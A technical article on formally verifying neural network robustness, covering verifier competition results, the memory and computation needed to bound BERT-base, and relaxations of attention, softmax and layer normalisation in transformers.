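The two wide networks share an architecture, but one caused eleven times as many timeouts as the other, even though it was tested with the smaller perturbation. Training explains at least part of the difference, because training for larger perturbations tends to produce networks that are easier to bound. The network with fewer timeouts is also much less accurate, at 58% on unmodified images against 85%, so many more of its properties are false and an attack can quickly disprove them. Width mattered only at 2/255, where the wider network caused more than twice as many timeouts as the narrower one.

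The second premise, that size decides which networks can be verified, is therefore too strong. All else equal, a larger network can be harder to verify, but the input region and how the network was trained can matter more than the parameter count.

### How the tools rank

α,β-CROWN, described in the scale argument as the best-performing verifier, still performs best. The competition gives the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scales the other tools' scores accordingly, so a benchmark with 18 instances counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the maximum scores were 1,600 and 2,400. The 2025 column uses the scores calculated without a tolerance for rounding.

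| Place | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| 4 | CORA, 987.2 | NeuralSAT, 1,725.5 |
| 5 | NNV, 796.4 | NNV, 1,149.5 |
| 6 | nnenum, 740.3 | CORA, 1,055.5 |
| 7 | SobolBox, 593.3 | Bright, 1,000.5 |

Vibecheck, a new verifier in 2026, came within 3% of the winner's score. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs with methods that other verifiers already used.

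α,β-CROWN lost nearly all its missing points in 2025 on CIFAR-100, where NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200. This was not a breakthrough in verifying larger networks. α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the same 200 properties, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. The scoring with a tolerance counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong, and NNV fell from first place on the benchmark to a score of zero. NNV's developers say that one of their methods scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees, though the competition report does not say which method produced these verdicts.

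### Counting BERT-base

The 2023 *ANTONIO* paper put α,β-CROWN's limit at a few hundred thousand nodes, so it should be compared with BERT-base's count of nonlinear units. Each layer has 3,072 GELUs per token, or 393,216 for a 128-token message, so one layer is already in that range, and all 12 layers have 4.7 million.

Attention adds other nonlinear operations. Each of the 12 heads in a layer computes a score for every pair of tokens, which gives 12 × 12 × 128², or about 2.4 million, scores in the whole network. The softmax takes the exponential of each score. A score is the dot product of a query and a key with 64 entries each, so the scores require 151 million multiplications. Both factors in these multiplications depend on the input, so the verifier has to relax their product, whereas in a ReLU network one factor is always a fixed weight. The attention-weighted sums of the value vectors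 require another 151 million such products.

A message to a chatbot is often much shorter than 128 tokens. "Are you a robot?" has five tokens if each word and the question mark count as one, and BERT adds two special tokens. The table compares this message with the 128-token one and with GPT-3. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and its feed-forward networks widen token vectors from 12,288 entries to 49,152.

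| | BERT-base, 7 tokens | BERT-base, 128 tokens | GPT-3, 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 110 million | 110 million | 175 billion |
| GELUs in one layer | 21,504 | 393,216 | 6.3 million |
| GELUs in all layers | 258,048 | 4.7 million | 604 million |
| Attention scores | 7,056 | 2.4 million | up to 76 million |
| Products behind the scores | 451,584 | 151 million | up to 9.7 billion |

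For the seven-token message, BERT-base has "a few hundred thousand" GELUs in total. By that measure, the encoder is about as large as the networks that the *ANTONIO* paper says verifiers can handle. Even the 128-token message involves fewer GELUs than VGG-16 has ReLUs. The number of nonlinear units therefore supports the scale argument little more than the number of parameters does, unless one also counts the products inside attention.

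However, a BERT unit is usually more trouble to a verifier than a VGG-16 unit, for three reasons.

A verifier has to relax only the unstable ReLUs, but it has to relax every GELU whose input varies. The relaxation adds little error far from zero, where a GELU is almost straight, but the error never disappears completely.

Attention also spreads a change much faster than convolution. A single pixel affects at most 576 units in VGG-16's first layer. If one word of a 128-token message varies, attention passes the variation to every other token, so all 393,216 GELUs in the first layer can vary. Unlike restricting the input region to a single pixel in VGG-16, restricting it to a single word therefore doesn't leave most of the network constant.

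The twelve layers also amount to 72 nonlinear steps in sequence from the embeddings to the final vector, because each layer has six: the products that give the attention scores, the softmax, the weighted sum of the values, a normalisation, the GELUs and another normalisation. VGG-16 has only 15 layers of ReLUs and five pooling steps, which take the largest value in each small patch.

GPT-3 has about 1,600 times as many parameters as BERT-base but only 128 times as many GELUs for a message of the same length. It computes at most 76 million attention scores for that message, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Some newer models with downloadable weights are even larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, because most of its layers contain many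 feed-forward networks and select a few for each token. This selection makes verification harder still, because if it could differ between two points in the region, the verifier has to allow for both possibilities.

### How much memory the bounds need

The weights of BERT-base take up about 440 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, a small fraction of a modern GPU's memory. The bounds can take up far more memory than the weights. To bound a hidden unit, a verifier works backwards from it until it has a linear function of the inputs. For a whole layer, the coefficients of these functions form a matrix with one row for each unit and one column for each input coordinate.

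Suppose that all the token embeddings in a 128-token message can vary. The input then has 128 × 768 = 98,304 coordinates, and the matrix for the 393,216 GELUs in one layer has

393,216 × 98,304 ≈ 38.7 billion entries.

At four bytes per entry, this matrix takes about 155 gigabytes, and the verifier needs a second matrix of the same size for the upper bounds. The largest GPU available in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory.

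The intermediate matrices can be even larger. Before the calculation for the second layer reaches the embeddings, it has to express each of that layer's 393,216 GELU inputs in terms of the first layer's 393,216 GELU outputs. The resulting matrix has 155 billion entries and takes up 618 gigabytes. If only one word could vary, the last matrix would shrink to 768 columns and 1.2 gigabytes, but the one between the two layers would stay the same size, because every token in the first layer depends on that word.

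Both dimensions of these matrices grow with the number of tokens, so the memory they need grows with the square of that number. For the seven-token message, the matrix that reaches back to the embeddings takes up about 460 megabytes and the one between two layers about 1.8 gigabytes. Both fit easily on the competition's GPU. Verifying a filter that reads short questions might therefore not run into this memory limit, at least when the verifier makes a single pass without optimising slopes or splitting cases.

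Even the large matrices don't have to be in memory all at once. Each row belongs to one unit and does not depend on the other rows, so a verifier can compute a few thousand rows at a time, keep only the resulting values of l and u, and discard the coefficients. This is called chunking. In the 128-token example, the widest rows take about 1.6 megabytes each, so at most about 15,000 fit into 24 gigabytes. One layer would need at least 26 chunks each for the lower and upper bounds, and more in practice because the weights and temporary results also take up memory.

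Chunking adds little arithmetic, but the chunks have to run one after another, and the total is already large. Carrying one row back through a layer takes about as many multiplications as running that layer forwards once. Bounding 393,216 GELUs in each of 12 layers, with every row carried back to the embeddings, takes roughly as much work as 2.6 million runs of the whole network for the lower bounds, and as much again for the upper bounds. At 1,000 runs per second, both sets would take almost an hour and a half, not counting the bounds on the attention scores. If the verifier then improved the slopes throughout the network in 100 steps, recomputing every bound at each step, it would need about six days. The VGG-16 instances in the competition had an average time limit of 20 minutes.

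A verifier can avoid most of this by using interval propagation for the hidden layers, at the price of much looser bounds.

### Splitting the work across several GPUs

Developers of large language models divide weights and calculations among many GPUs during training. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques for doing this to the software behind α,β-CROWN. All of the paper's experiments used two GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

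Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across GPUs, and each GPU computes with its own part. The largest network in the experiments had 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs and a single output. It had about 1.07 billion weights, almost ten times as many parameters as BERT-base. Bounding its output for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two.

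This network is unusually easy to bound despite its size. Its ReLUs come directly after the first matrix multiplication, so their inputs are linear functions of the network's inputs, with coefficients given by the weight matrix. The verifier therefore needs no further backward passes to find l and u. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured only memory in this test, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove a useful property.

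Tensor parallelism loosened the bounds in deeper networks. Finding l and u for ReLUs in the divided layers would have required the GPUs to exchange data at every step of every backward pass, so the software used interval propagation for those units instead. On digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, the lower bounds differed from those computed on a single GPU by at most 0.00000006 for the network labelled 256×2, 5.64 for 256×4 and 792 for 256×6, where the second number is the depth. The bounds remained sound, but a lower bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything. Because the layers had the same width in all three networks, the results also show how quickly bounds can loosen with depth.

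The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. Just before computing a layer, each GPU collects the missing part of that layer's weight matrix from the other GPU, and it deletes the full matrix afterwards. Both GPUs do the same arithmetic as a single GPU would. In networks with layers at least 4,096 units wide, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%, for example from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes in a network with eight layers of 4,096 units. The saving is limited because every GPU still holds the full matrices of coefficients. In the 128-token example, dividing BERT-base's 440 megabytes of weights would not shrink the 155-gigabyte matrix.

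Dividing the weights did not save memory in branch and bound either. α,β-CROWN stores separate slopes for each subproblem it processes at the same time, and these quickly take up more memory than the network. One digit classifier had 1.5 megabytes of weights but needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its slopes when the verifier worked on 4,096 subproblems at once. With two GPUs, each needed slightly more memory than a single GPU had, because exchanging weights added overhead. A vision transformer from the competition, with only 0.3 megabytes of weights, used about a gigabyte on each GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that dividing the slopes should be the next step.

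More memory lets a verifier finish a calculation that would otherwise not fit, or do more of it at once, but it does not tighten the result of that calculation. Bounds computed with fully sharded weights were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU. In the two-ReLU example, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on any machine. Memory helps indirectly when it lets a verifier replace intervals with linear bounds in the hidden layers, or examine more subproblems before time runs out. Once the calculation fits, only a tighter relaxation, better slopes or more splitting can improve the bound.

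## Why attention makes the bounds loose

A ReLU is easy to relax because it has one input and its graph is two straight pieces, so a single split makes it linear. No nonlinear operation in a BERT layer has both properties.

| Operation | Formula | What varies | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query–key product | q·k | two numbers | saddle |
| Softmax | exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)) | every score in the row | curved |
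| Weight–value product | a·v | two numbers | saddle |
| Layer normalisation | (x − mean) / standard deviation | every entry of the vector | curved |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | one number | curved |

Here q, k and v are single entries of a query, a key and a value, a is an attention weight, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

### Planes that enclose a product

To push linear bounds through a product xy, a verifier needs one plane that lies above the saddle-shaped surface z = xy and one that lies below it. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y between c and d. Then x − a, b − x, y − c and d − y are never negative, and neither is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out gives two lower planes and two upper planes:

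(x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ cx + ay − ac

(b − x)(d − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ dx + by − bd

(x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ dx + ay − ad

(b − x)(y − c) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ cx + by − bc

Each plane's error equals the product it was derived from. For example, dx + ay − ad exceeds xy by (x − a)(d − y). This error is zero along two edges of the rectangle and largest at the corner where x = b and y = c. Each plane's average error over the rectangle is half the width of x's range times half the width of y's.

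In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used one upper and one lower plane in the first verification method for transformers. They looked for the planes that leave the least volume between plane and surface, and found that the two upper planes leave equal volumes, as do the two lower ones.

Now let x and y both range from −r to r. The upper planes become

xy ≤ rx − ry + r² and xy ≤ −rx + ry + r².

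At the centre, where x = y = 0, both planes have height r² although the product is 0. No other upper plane is lower there. The product equals r² at the opposite corners (r, r) and (−r, −r), so any upper plane must have height at least r² at both. Its height at the centre, halfway between them, is the average of its heights at the two corners, so it is also at least r².

Moving the ranges away from zero does not change the error at the centre. If x = x₀ + s and y = y₀ + t, where x₀ and y₀ are the centres of the ranges, then xy = x₀y₀ + x₀t + y₀s + st. Only st is nonlinear, so the error depends only on the half-widths. It falls to a quarter when both half-widths are halved, and to zero when either factor is fixed.

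The lower of the two upper planes at each point would be a tighter bound than either plane alone. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, point out that this combined bound is no longer linear, and that carrying both planes forward for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. Their solution is to write the minimum of two planes U₁ and U₂ with a ReLU,

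min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − max(0, U₁ − U₂),

and to relax the ReLU with the usual methods. Using its lower line, with slope α, gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, reach the same family of planes by blending U₁ and U₂ directly. They tune the blend for each product by gradient descent, much as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of ReLUs, and improved on the fixed planes in more than 85% of their test cases. But in the symmetric example every blend still has height r² at the centre. Tuning can only move the error to places where it does less harm to the property in question.

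### From products to attention weights

In BERT-base, one attention score is the sum of 64 such products divided by 8, the square root of 64. If every query and key entry ranges from −r to r, the true score at the centre, where every entry is 0, is 0, but the linear upper bound there is at least 64r²/8 = 8r². The softmax takes the exponential of the score, so an error added to the score multiplies the exponential. The table shows the result for a seven-token message, such as "Are you a robot?" with BERT's two special tokens, when all scores lie between −8r² and 8r². At the centre, each token receives one seventh of the attention, or 14.3%.

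| r | Error in the score | Factor after the exponential | Possible weight of one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 12.4% to 16.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 2.05 | 3.8% to 41.3% |
| 1 | 8 | 2,981 | almost 0% to almost 100% |

When the input region has size r = 0.1, the bounds on where the head attends are nearly exact, but at r = 1 they give no information. How hard it is to bound attention, even for the same head, therefore depends on the size of the input region.

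In a trained model, the 64 query entries and 64 key entries usually cannot all move independently, because they are all functions of the same token vectors. If they could, some input would produce a score of 8r², and the range itself would be correct.

To bound the softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponential of each score, add the exponentials, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply each exponential by that reciprocal. Two straight lines bound each exponential. The upper line joins the ends of the curve over the range of possible scores, and the lower line touches the curve at one point. That point must be less than 1 above the lower end of the range, or the lower line would reach zero and the reciprocal would have no finite bound. For scores between −8 and 8, the lines bound exp(0), which is 1, between 0.007 and 1,490. For scores between −0.08 and 0.08, the bounds are 1 and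 1.003.

A verifier that works in steps can also lose track of the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. A head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so if all values lie between −1 and 1, the output does too. But if the bounds let each of seven weights vary independently from 0 to 1, the sum of the seven weighted values can reach 7.

### The best bound from score intervals

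Later methods treat the softmax as a single operation. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve one version of the problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has an interval for each score and needs the smallest possible value of

c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₙaₙ,

where the aⱼ are the attention weights and the cⱼ are fixed coefficients that describe how the rest of the network uses them. This sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising one score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient, so the average moves in the same direction however far the score rises. Each score can therefore go to one end of its interval without making the minimum worse.

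That leaves 2ⁿ combinations of ends, but only n + 1 of them need checking. The average is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and the others have their lowest. After sorting the coefficients, we only need to find where to switch from high to low. For 128 tokens, this means 129 candidates instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

Suppose three tokens have coefficients −1, 0 and 2, and each score lies between −1 and 1. The exponentials then lie between 0.368 and 2.718, and the four candidates are:

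| Tokens with the highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 0.333 |
| the token with −1 | −0.574 |
| the tokens with −1 and 0 | −0.342 |
| all three | 0.333 |

The exact minimum is −0.574.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small attention-based classifiers of handwritten digits. On a network that distinguishes 0 from 1 using images split into 16 patches, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, standard CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new verifier for 77.8%. With ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. The poor relaxation of the softmax had clearly prevented many proofs, but fixing it still left most of the ten-digit cases unproved.

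They also proved that no sound method can compute a tighter bound from only the coefficients and the score intervals. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals don't contain, such as how the scores depend on one another or how a token's score depends on its value.

A two-token head based on a construction in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows how much this missing information can affect a bound. One token depends on a number t between −0.5 and 0.5, with score t/2 and value −2t. The other token always has score 0 and value −1. When t = −0.5, the first token has its highest value, 1, but its lowest score, −0.25, so its weight is only 0.438. The output is 0.438 − 0.562 = −0.124, which is the true maximum. A method that has only intervals must combine the highest value with the highest score, 0.25, which gives a weight of 0.562 and an output of +0.124.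 Such a method therefore cannot prove that the output stays negative, even though it does.

### Layer normalisation and GELU

Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. To bound this, a verifier has to relax a square for every entry, then a square root, a reciprocal and another product. The squares loosen the bounds most. If an entry can fall on either side of the mean, the lower bound on its squared deviation is 0. When this is true of many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation gets close to 0, and the upper bound on the normalised vector becomes very large.

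Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division from the normalisation and keeping only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. On one-layer classifiers of Yelp reviews, they compared the certified radius for changes to one word's vector with the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that flips the prediction. The certified radius averaged 0.13% of that distance with standard normalisation and 48% without the division. Accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. That small loss is worth accepting for someone training a new filter, but the change doesn't help with a pretrained BERT, whose weights depend on the division.

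GELU is easier to bound than its curve suggests. For inputs between −1 and 1, the line joining the ends of its graph is 0.34 too high at zero, compared with 0.5 for a ReLU. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the error falls to 0.004 for GELU but only to 0.05 for ReLU, because GELU is almost straight over a narrow range and ReLU still has a corner at zero. The ReLU's advantage is that its error disappears completely when the neuron is stable or the verifier splits its input range at zero.

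### How the error grows from layer to layer

Every relaxation widens the ranges of the numbers that enter the next layer. Doubling the width of a range doubles a ReLU's error at zero, but doubling both ranges in a product of two varying numbers quadruples the error, which the exponential then magnifies. Suppose the query and key entries actually vary by 0.3 in either direction. The error in a score is then 0.72, which becomes a factor of 2 after the exponential. If loose bounds from earlier layers widen the 0.3 to 0.6, the error is 2.88 and the factor is 18. At 1.2, the error is 11.52 and the factor is about 100,000.

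This problem can be smaller in the first layer. If only one token of a seven-token message varies, a head in the first layer computes 49 scores, but only the varying token's score with itself multiplies a varying query by a varying key. The other 48 are constant or exactly linear in the input. After the first layer, every token depends on the varying one, so from the second layer on, all 49 scores contain products of two varying numbers.

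Two measurements are consistent with looseness compounding across layers. Shi and colleagues found that with interval propagation, which is looser than linear bounds, the certified radius for changes to a single word's vector shrank by a factor of at least 300 with each added layer. Huang and colleagues compared the widths of the ranges computed with their tuned planes and with fixed ones at the six places where a three-layer transformer multiplies varying quantities. The advantage of the tuned planes grew with depth, as expected if small early reductions in width compound.

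### Which part of attention is hard

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi name softmax attention as the reason transformers are harder to verify than other networks. Ataei argues that the softmax is not where the difficulty lies. The analysis isolates one attention head with fixed weights. Its input tokens vary within given regions, and the question is how large its output can become along one chosen direction. How hard this is to answer depends on what varies:

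| What varies | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|
| Scores in separate intervals, with fixed values | easy, by sorting |
| Keys and values, with a fixed query | possible in polynomial time for boxes and ellipsoids |
| All tokens, each chosen from a list | possible in polynomial time |
| A query and a key together, in boxes | NP-hard, even with two tokens |

The softmax appears in every row, including the easy ones. It also limits how much the attention weights can change. If no score changes by more than 0.1, the absolute changes in the attention weights add up to at most 0.1, regardless of the number of tokens.

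The NP-hardness proof uses a head with two tokens whose values are fixed at 1 and 0. The output is then just the attention weight of the token with value 1, which rises with its score, so the worst case is the input with the highest score. That score is a sum of products of query entries and key entries, multiplied by fixed coefficients. Take a small case with two query entries u₁ and u₂ and two key entries w₁ and w₂, all between −1 and 1, and the sum

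u₁w₁ + u₁w₂ + u₂w₁ − u₂w₂.

Each of the four terms can reach 1, but not all at once. The maximum occurs with every entry at 1 or −1. The product of the four terms is then always −1, so at least one term must be −1 and the sum is at most 2. With many entries, finding the maximum means choosing among exponentially many combinations of signs. Ataei shows that this choice can encode the maximum cut problem, an NP-hard problem that asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them.

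Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. If the score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always come within 0.5% of the output's full range, unless P = NP. So if P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time verifier must be at least that loose on some heads.

These theorems concern the worst head anyone could construct, not a typical trained one. The proof uses only two tokens but lets their vectors have arbitrarily many entries, so it doesn't show that any particular head with 64-entry queries is hard. The proof also needs the tokens to vary in boxes, because the corners of a box encode the choice of signs. When two tokens vary in balls around zero and their values are fixed, the worst case is easy to compute. It is not known whether this is still true for balls with more tokens or varying values.

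A fixed query makes the problem easy because it separates the tokens. Write hⱼ for the value of token j along the chosen direction. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

exp(s₁)(h₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(hₙ − λ) > 0.

If the query is fixed, the score and value of token j depend only on that token. A program can therefore maximise each token's term separately, add the maxima and check the sign of the sum. Repeating this for different values of λ narrows down the worst case.

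Lists of substitutions work the same way, with one run for each candidate in the query position. If each of seven words has ten possible replacements, there are ten million messages, but the program needs only about 600 scores. This method could suit a filter that has to handle synonyms, but it is exact only for heads in the first layer, where each token vector depends on a single word. In the second layer, each vector depends on the whole message, so the lists are no longer separate. Similarly, a user cannot change the special token from which BERT's classifier head reads, so that token's queries are fixed in the first layer but not in later ones.

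### The cost of bounding one operation at a time

Ataei also explains why linear bound propagation is loose on attention even where the problem is not hopeless. The method bounds each product, exponential or square separately and then adds up the errors. The operations rarely reach their largest errors on the same input, so this total is usually larger than the true error from curvature, which is the maximum over all the operations together. In the sum of four terms above, bounding each product with planes gives an upper bound of at least 4, while the true maximum is 2.

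The gap can be much larger. Suppose a query and a key, each with 64 entries, can be any vectors of length at most 1. Their dot product is at most 1, so the score is at most 1/8. But each entry can be anything from −1 to 1, so separate planes for the 64 products give a bound of at least 8, which is 64 times too high. The bound on the variance inside layer normalisation can be 767 times too high in a model with 768-entry vectors. If a vector can move by a distance ρ from a point where all its entries are equal, the sum of its squared deviations from the mean is at most ρ². But each of the 768 squared deviations can be nearly ρ², and a method that bounds them separately adds up all 768 maximums.

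Better slopes cannot remove this excess, because each plane must pass above the centre by at least the amount derived earlier, whatever its slope, and these amounts add up. The result resembles the convex relaxation barrier for ReLU networks but concerns errors from curvature. Ataei proves it only for functions whose value and slope are zero at the original input. The output of a whole head also has a linear part, so applying the result to heads is an interpretation.

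Ataei's alternative is a conic relaxation, which bounds the operations of a head jointly. It replaces every product of two varying quantities with a new variable and collects these variables in a matrix. In the real network, the square of any weighted sum of the quantities is at least zero, so the relaxation requires the matrix to satisfy this condition for every weighted sum. For the sum of four terms, a relaxation of this type gives a bound of 2√2, about 2.83, instead of 4. For the softmax, the relaxation keeps each attention weight between the exponential curve and the line joining its ends.

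Ataei proves that, for every head, the error of this relaxation shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation's radius. The output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius roughly halves the error relative to that movement. Ataei also proves that the order of the error cannot be improved for this relaxation, because for some heads it is exactly quadratic.

### Tests on the heads of GPT-2

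GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Ataei tested all 144 heads on five short prompts. Every vector a head reads could move in any direction by a set fraction of its length, except that the query stayed fixed in some tests. The table gives each method's median error as a percentage of the distance the output can actually move. The error is measured against the exact worst case when the query is fixed, and against the worst input a search found when the query varies.

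| Query | Size of change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, but it started much higher. Increasing α-CROWN's slope optimisation from 20 to 500 rounds changed its median disadvantage by less than 0.1%, as the argument about separate maxima would suggest.

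In the row for a varying query and a 1% change, CROWN's error was more than twice the entire distance the output could move. This bears on the scale argument because the tests used only five tokens and one GPT-2 head, which has about 200,000 weights, far fewer than many image classifiers that verifiers handle. Linear bounds are therefore nearly useless at this radius even for a small piece of a transformer.

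GPT-2's attention was very sensitive to small changes. With changes of 0.1%, the score intervals typically allowed the most uncertain attention weight in a head to vary by a factor of about 1.3. The factor rose to about 14 with changes of 1% and nearly 190 with changes of 2%. On small artificial heads, all the methods, including the conic one, were loose at that level of uncertainty. On one prompt with changes of 1%, splitting the score intervals into cases reduced the median gap between the conic bound and the worst known input from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's movement.

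Ataei also tested a complete GPT-2 layer, including its normalisations and feed-forward network. He changed one token's vector by 0.05% to 0.2% of its length and measured only the curved part of the layer's response, which is what remains after subtracting a linear approximation. The sum of separate maxima was typically 140 times the true maximum. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.3 to 2.3 times that sum, so the theory explains most of the bound's looseness. The figure of 140 does not apply to the layer's whole response, because the curved part is small for such tiny changes.

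In this test, the activation function in the feed-forward network and the products of attention weights and values accounted for 79% to 92% of the sum. The query–key product makes the exact problem NP-hard, but at small radii most of the looseness in practice comes from other operations.

The conic relaxation is much slower than linear bounds. With a varying query, it took a median of 22 seconds per head for five tokens, 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen. CROWN took at most 0.02 seconds in the five-token tests. At the thirteen-token speed, covering all 144 heads for one query position and one output direction would take about 15 hours. Ataei describes a lighter version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but has not measured how much accuracy it loses.

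The conic relaxation also certifies only one head at a time. A proof about GPT-2's prediction would have to carry bounds through all 12 layers, including their normalisations and feed-forward networks. Ataei leaves that extension to future work.

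## Transformers that have been verified end to end

Since 2020, several groups have propagated bounds from the input to the class scores of transformers smaller than GPT-2, first in text classifiers and later in image classifiers.

Most of the text studies move the vector of one word and look for the certified radius, the largest distance within which the verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same. The radii below are in ℓ2 distance (straight-line distance) or ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes in all entries).

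### The first proofs

In 2020, Shi and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers from scratch on Yelp reviews and on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The networks had one to three layers, each with four attention heads and a feed-forward network with 512 ReLUs per token. Each token vector had 256 entries, and the normalisation did not divide by the standard deviation.

Backward substitution through attention takes a lot of computation because the verifier needs coefficients for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues reduced the computation by carrying bounds forwards through the attention layers, so that each intermediate value has bounds that are linear functions of the perturbed word alone, however long the sentence is. They kept backward substitution for the rest of the network, where it gives tighter bounds. On a reduced Yelp model, a purely backward method certified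 an average ℓ2 radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds. The combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, and a purely forward method certified 0.599 in 12 seconds.

To judge the certified radii, they also tried every word in the vocabulary at each position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the prediction. The table gives average ℓ2 distances over ten test sentences per dataset.

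| Layers | Yelp, certified | Yelp, nearest word that flips | SST, certified | SST, nearest word that flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Between one layer and three, the certified radius on Yelp fell by a factor of almost seven, while the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction stayed about the same. The true radius lies between the certified radius and that distance. Some of the gap may be real fragility, since a vector that belongs to no word could flip the prediction at a shorter distance. But the distance for actual words changed little with depth, which suggests that most of the decline in certified radius comes from looser bounds.

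The rate of decline differs between networks. If each rate stayed constant up to BERT-base's twelve layers, the certified radius would be about 0.00001 based on the Yelp figures and about 0.002 based on the SST figures. The gap shows how sensitive the extrapolation is to the rate, and three points are too few for a forecast.

Letting two words vary instead of one roughly halved the certified radius. On Yelp, the two-word radius averaged 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers, although these tests used shorter sentences. Restoring the division in the normalisation reduced the radius far more, as in the one-layer comparison described earlier. In the two-layer Yelp network, the radius fell from 14% to 0.016% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction.

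### Zonotopes

In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced another method, DeepT, and applied it to deeper networks. It represents the possible values inside the network as a zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms. Suppose a query entry is 1 + 0.1e and a key entry is 1 − 0.1e, where e can be anything from −1 to 1. With intervals, we know only that both entries lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so the bounds on their product are 0.81 and 1.21. The zonotope expressions share the term e, so they also show that one entry falls when the other rises. Multiplying them gives 1 − 0.01e², which lies between 0.99 and 1.

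A zonotope must stay linear in its noise terms, so each product adds a new term to cover the quadratic part, and the number of terms grows with depth. DeepT merges some of these terms to limit the computation. It also uses the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT does not certify more than the purely backward version of the 2020 method, but it is considerably more efficient.

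### An exact answer for a very small transformer

In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) computed the true radius instead of a lower bound. To make this possible, they replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear. For two tokens with scores t and 0, the first token's weight is (t + 1)/2 when t is between −1 and 1, exactly 1 above that range, and exactly 0 below it. Binary variables can encode these linear pieces, as they do for a ReLU. The products of queries and keys remain quadratic, so this gives a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which they passed to a commercial solver.

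The network predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. It has one layer with two attention heads, each with four-entry queries and keys, and reads ten time steps of 14 measurements. Only the last time step could vary, but the program still had about 2,500 binary variables. Most came from sparsemax, which has to sort the attention scores. Sorting ten scores takes a 10 × 10 table of binary variables, and two heads with ten rows of scores each need 20 such tables, or 2,000 variables. One BERT-base layer reading 128 tokens would need about 25 million variables just for sorting.

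On five samples, the plain encoding took an average of 39 minutes and did not always finish within an hour. Tightening the intervals for the sparsemax outputs and searching outwards from close to the original input reduced the average to under four minutes. The sparsemax network was no less accurate than a comparable softmax network, classifying 98.3% of cases correctly against 98.0%.

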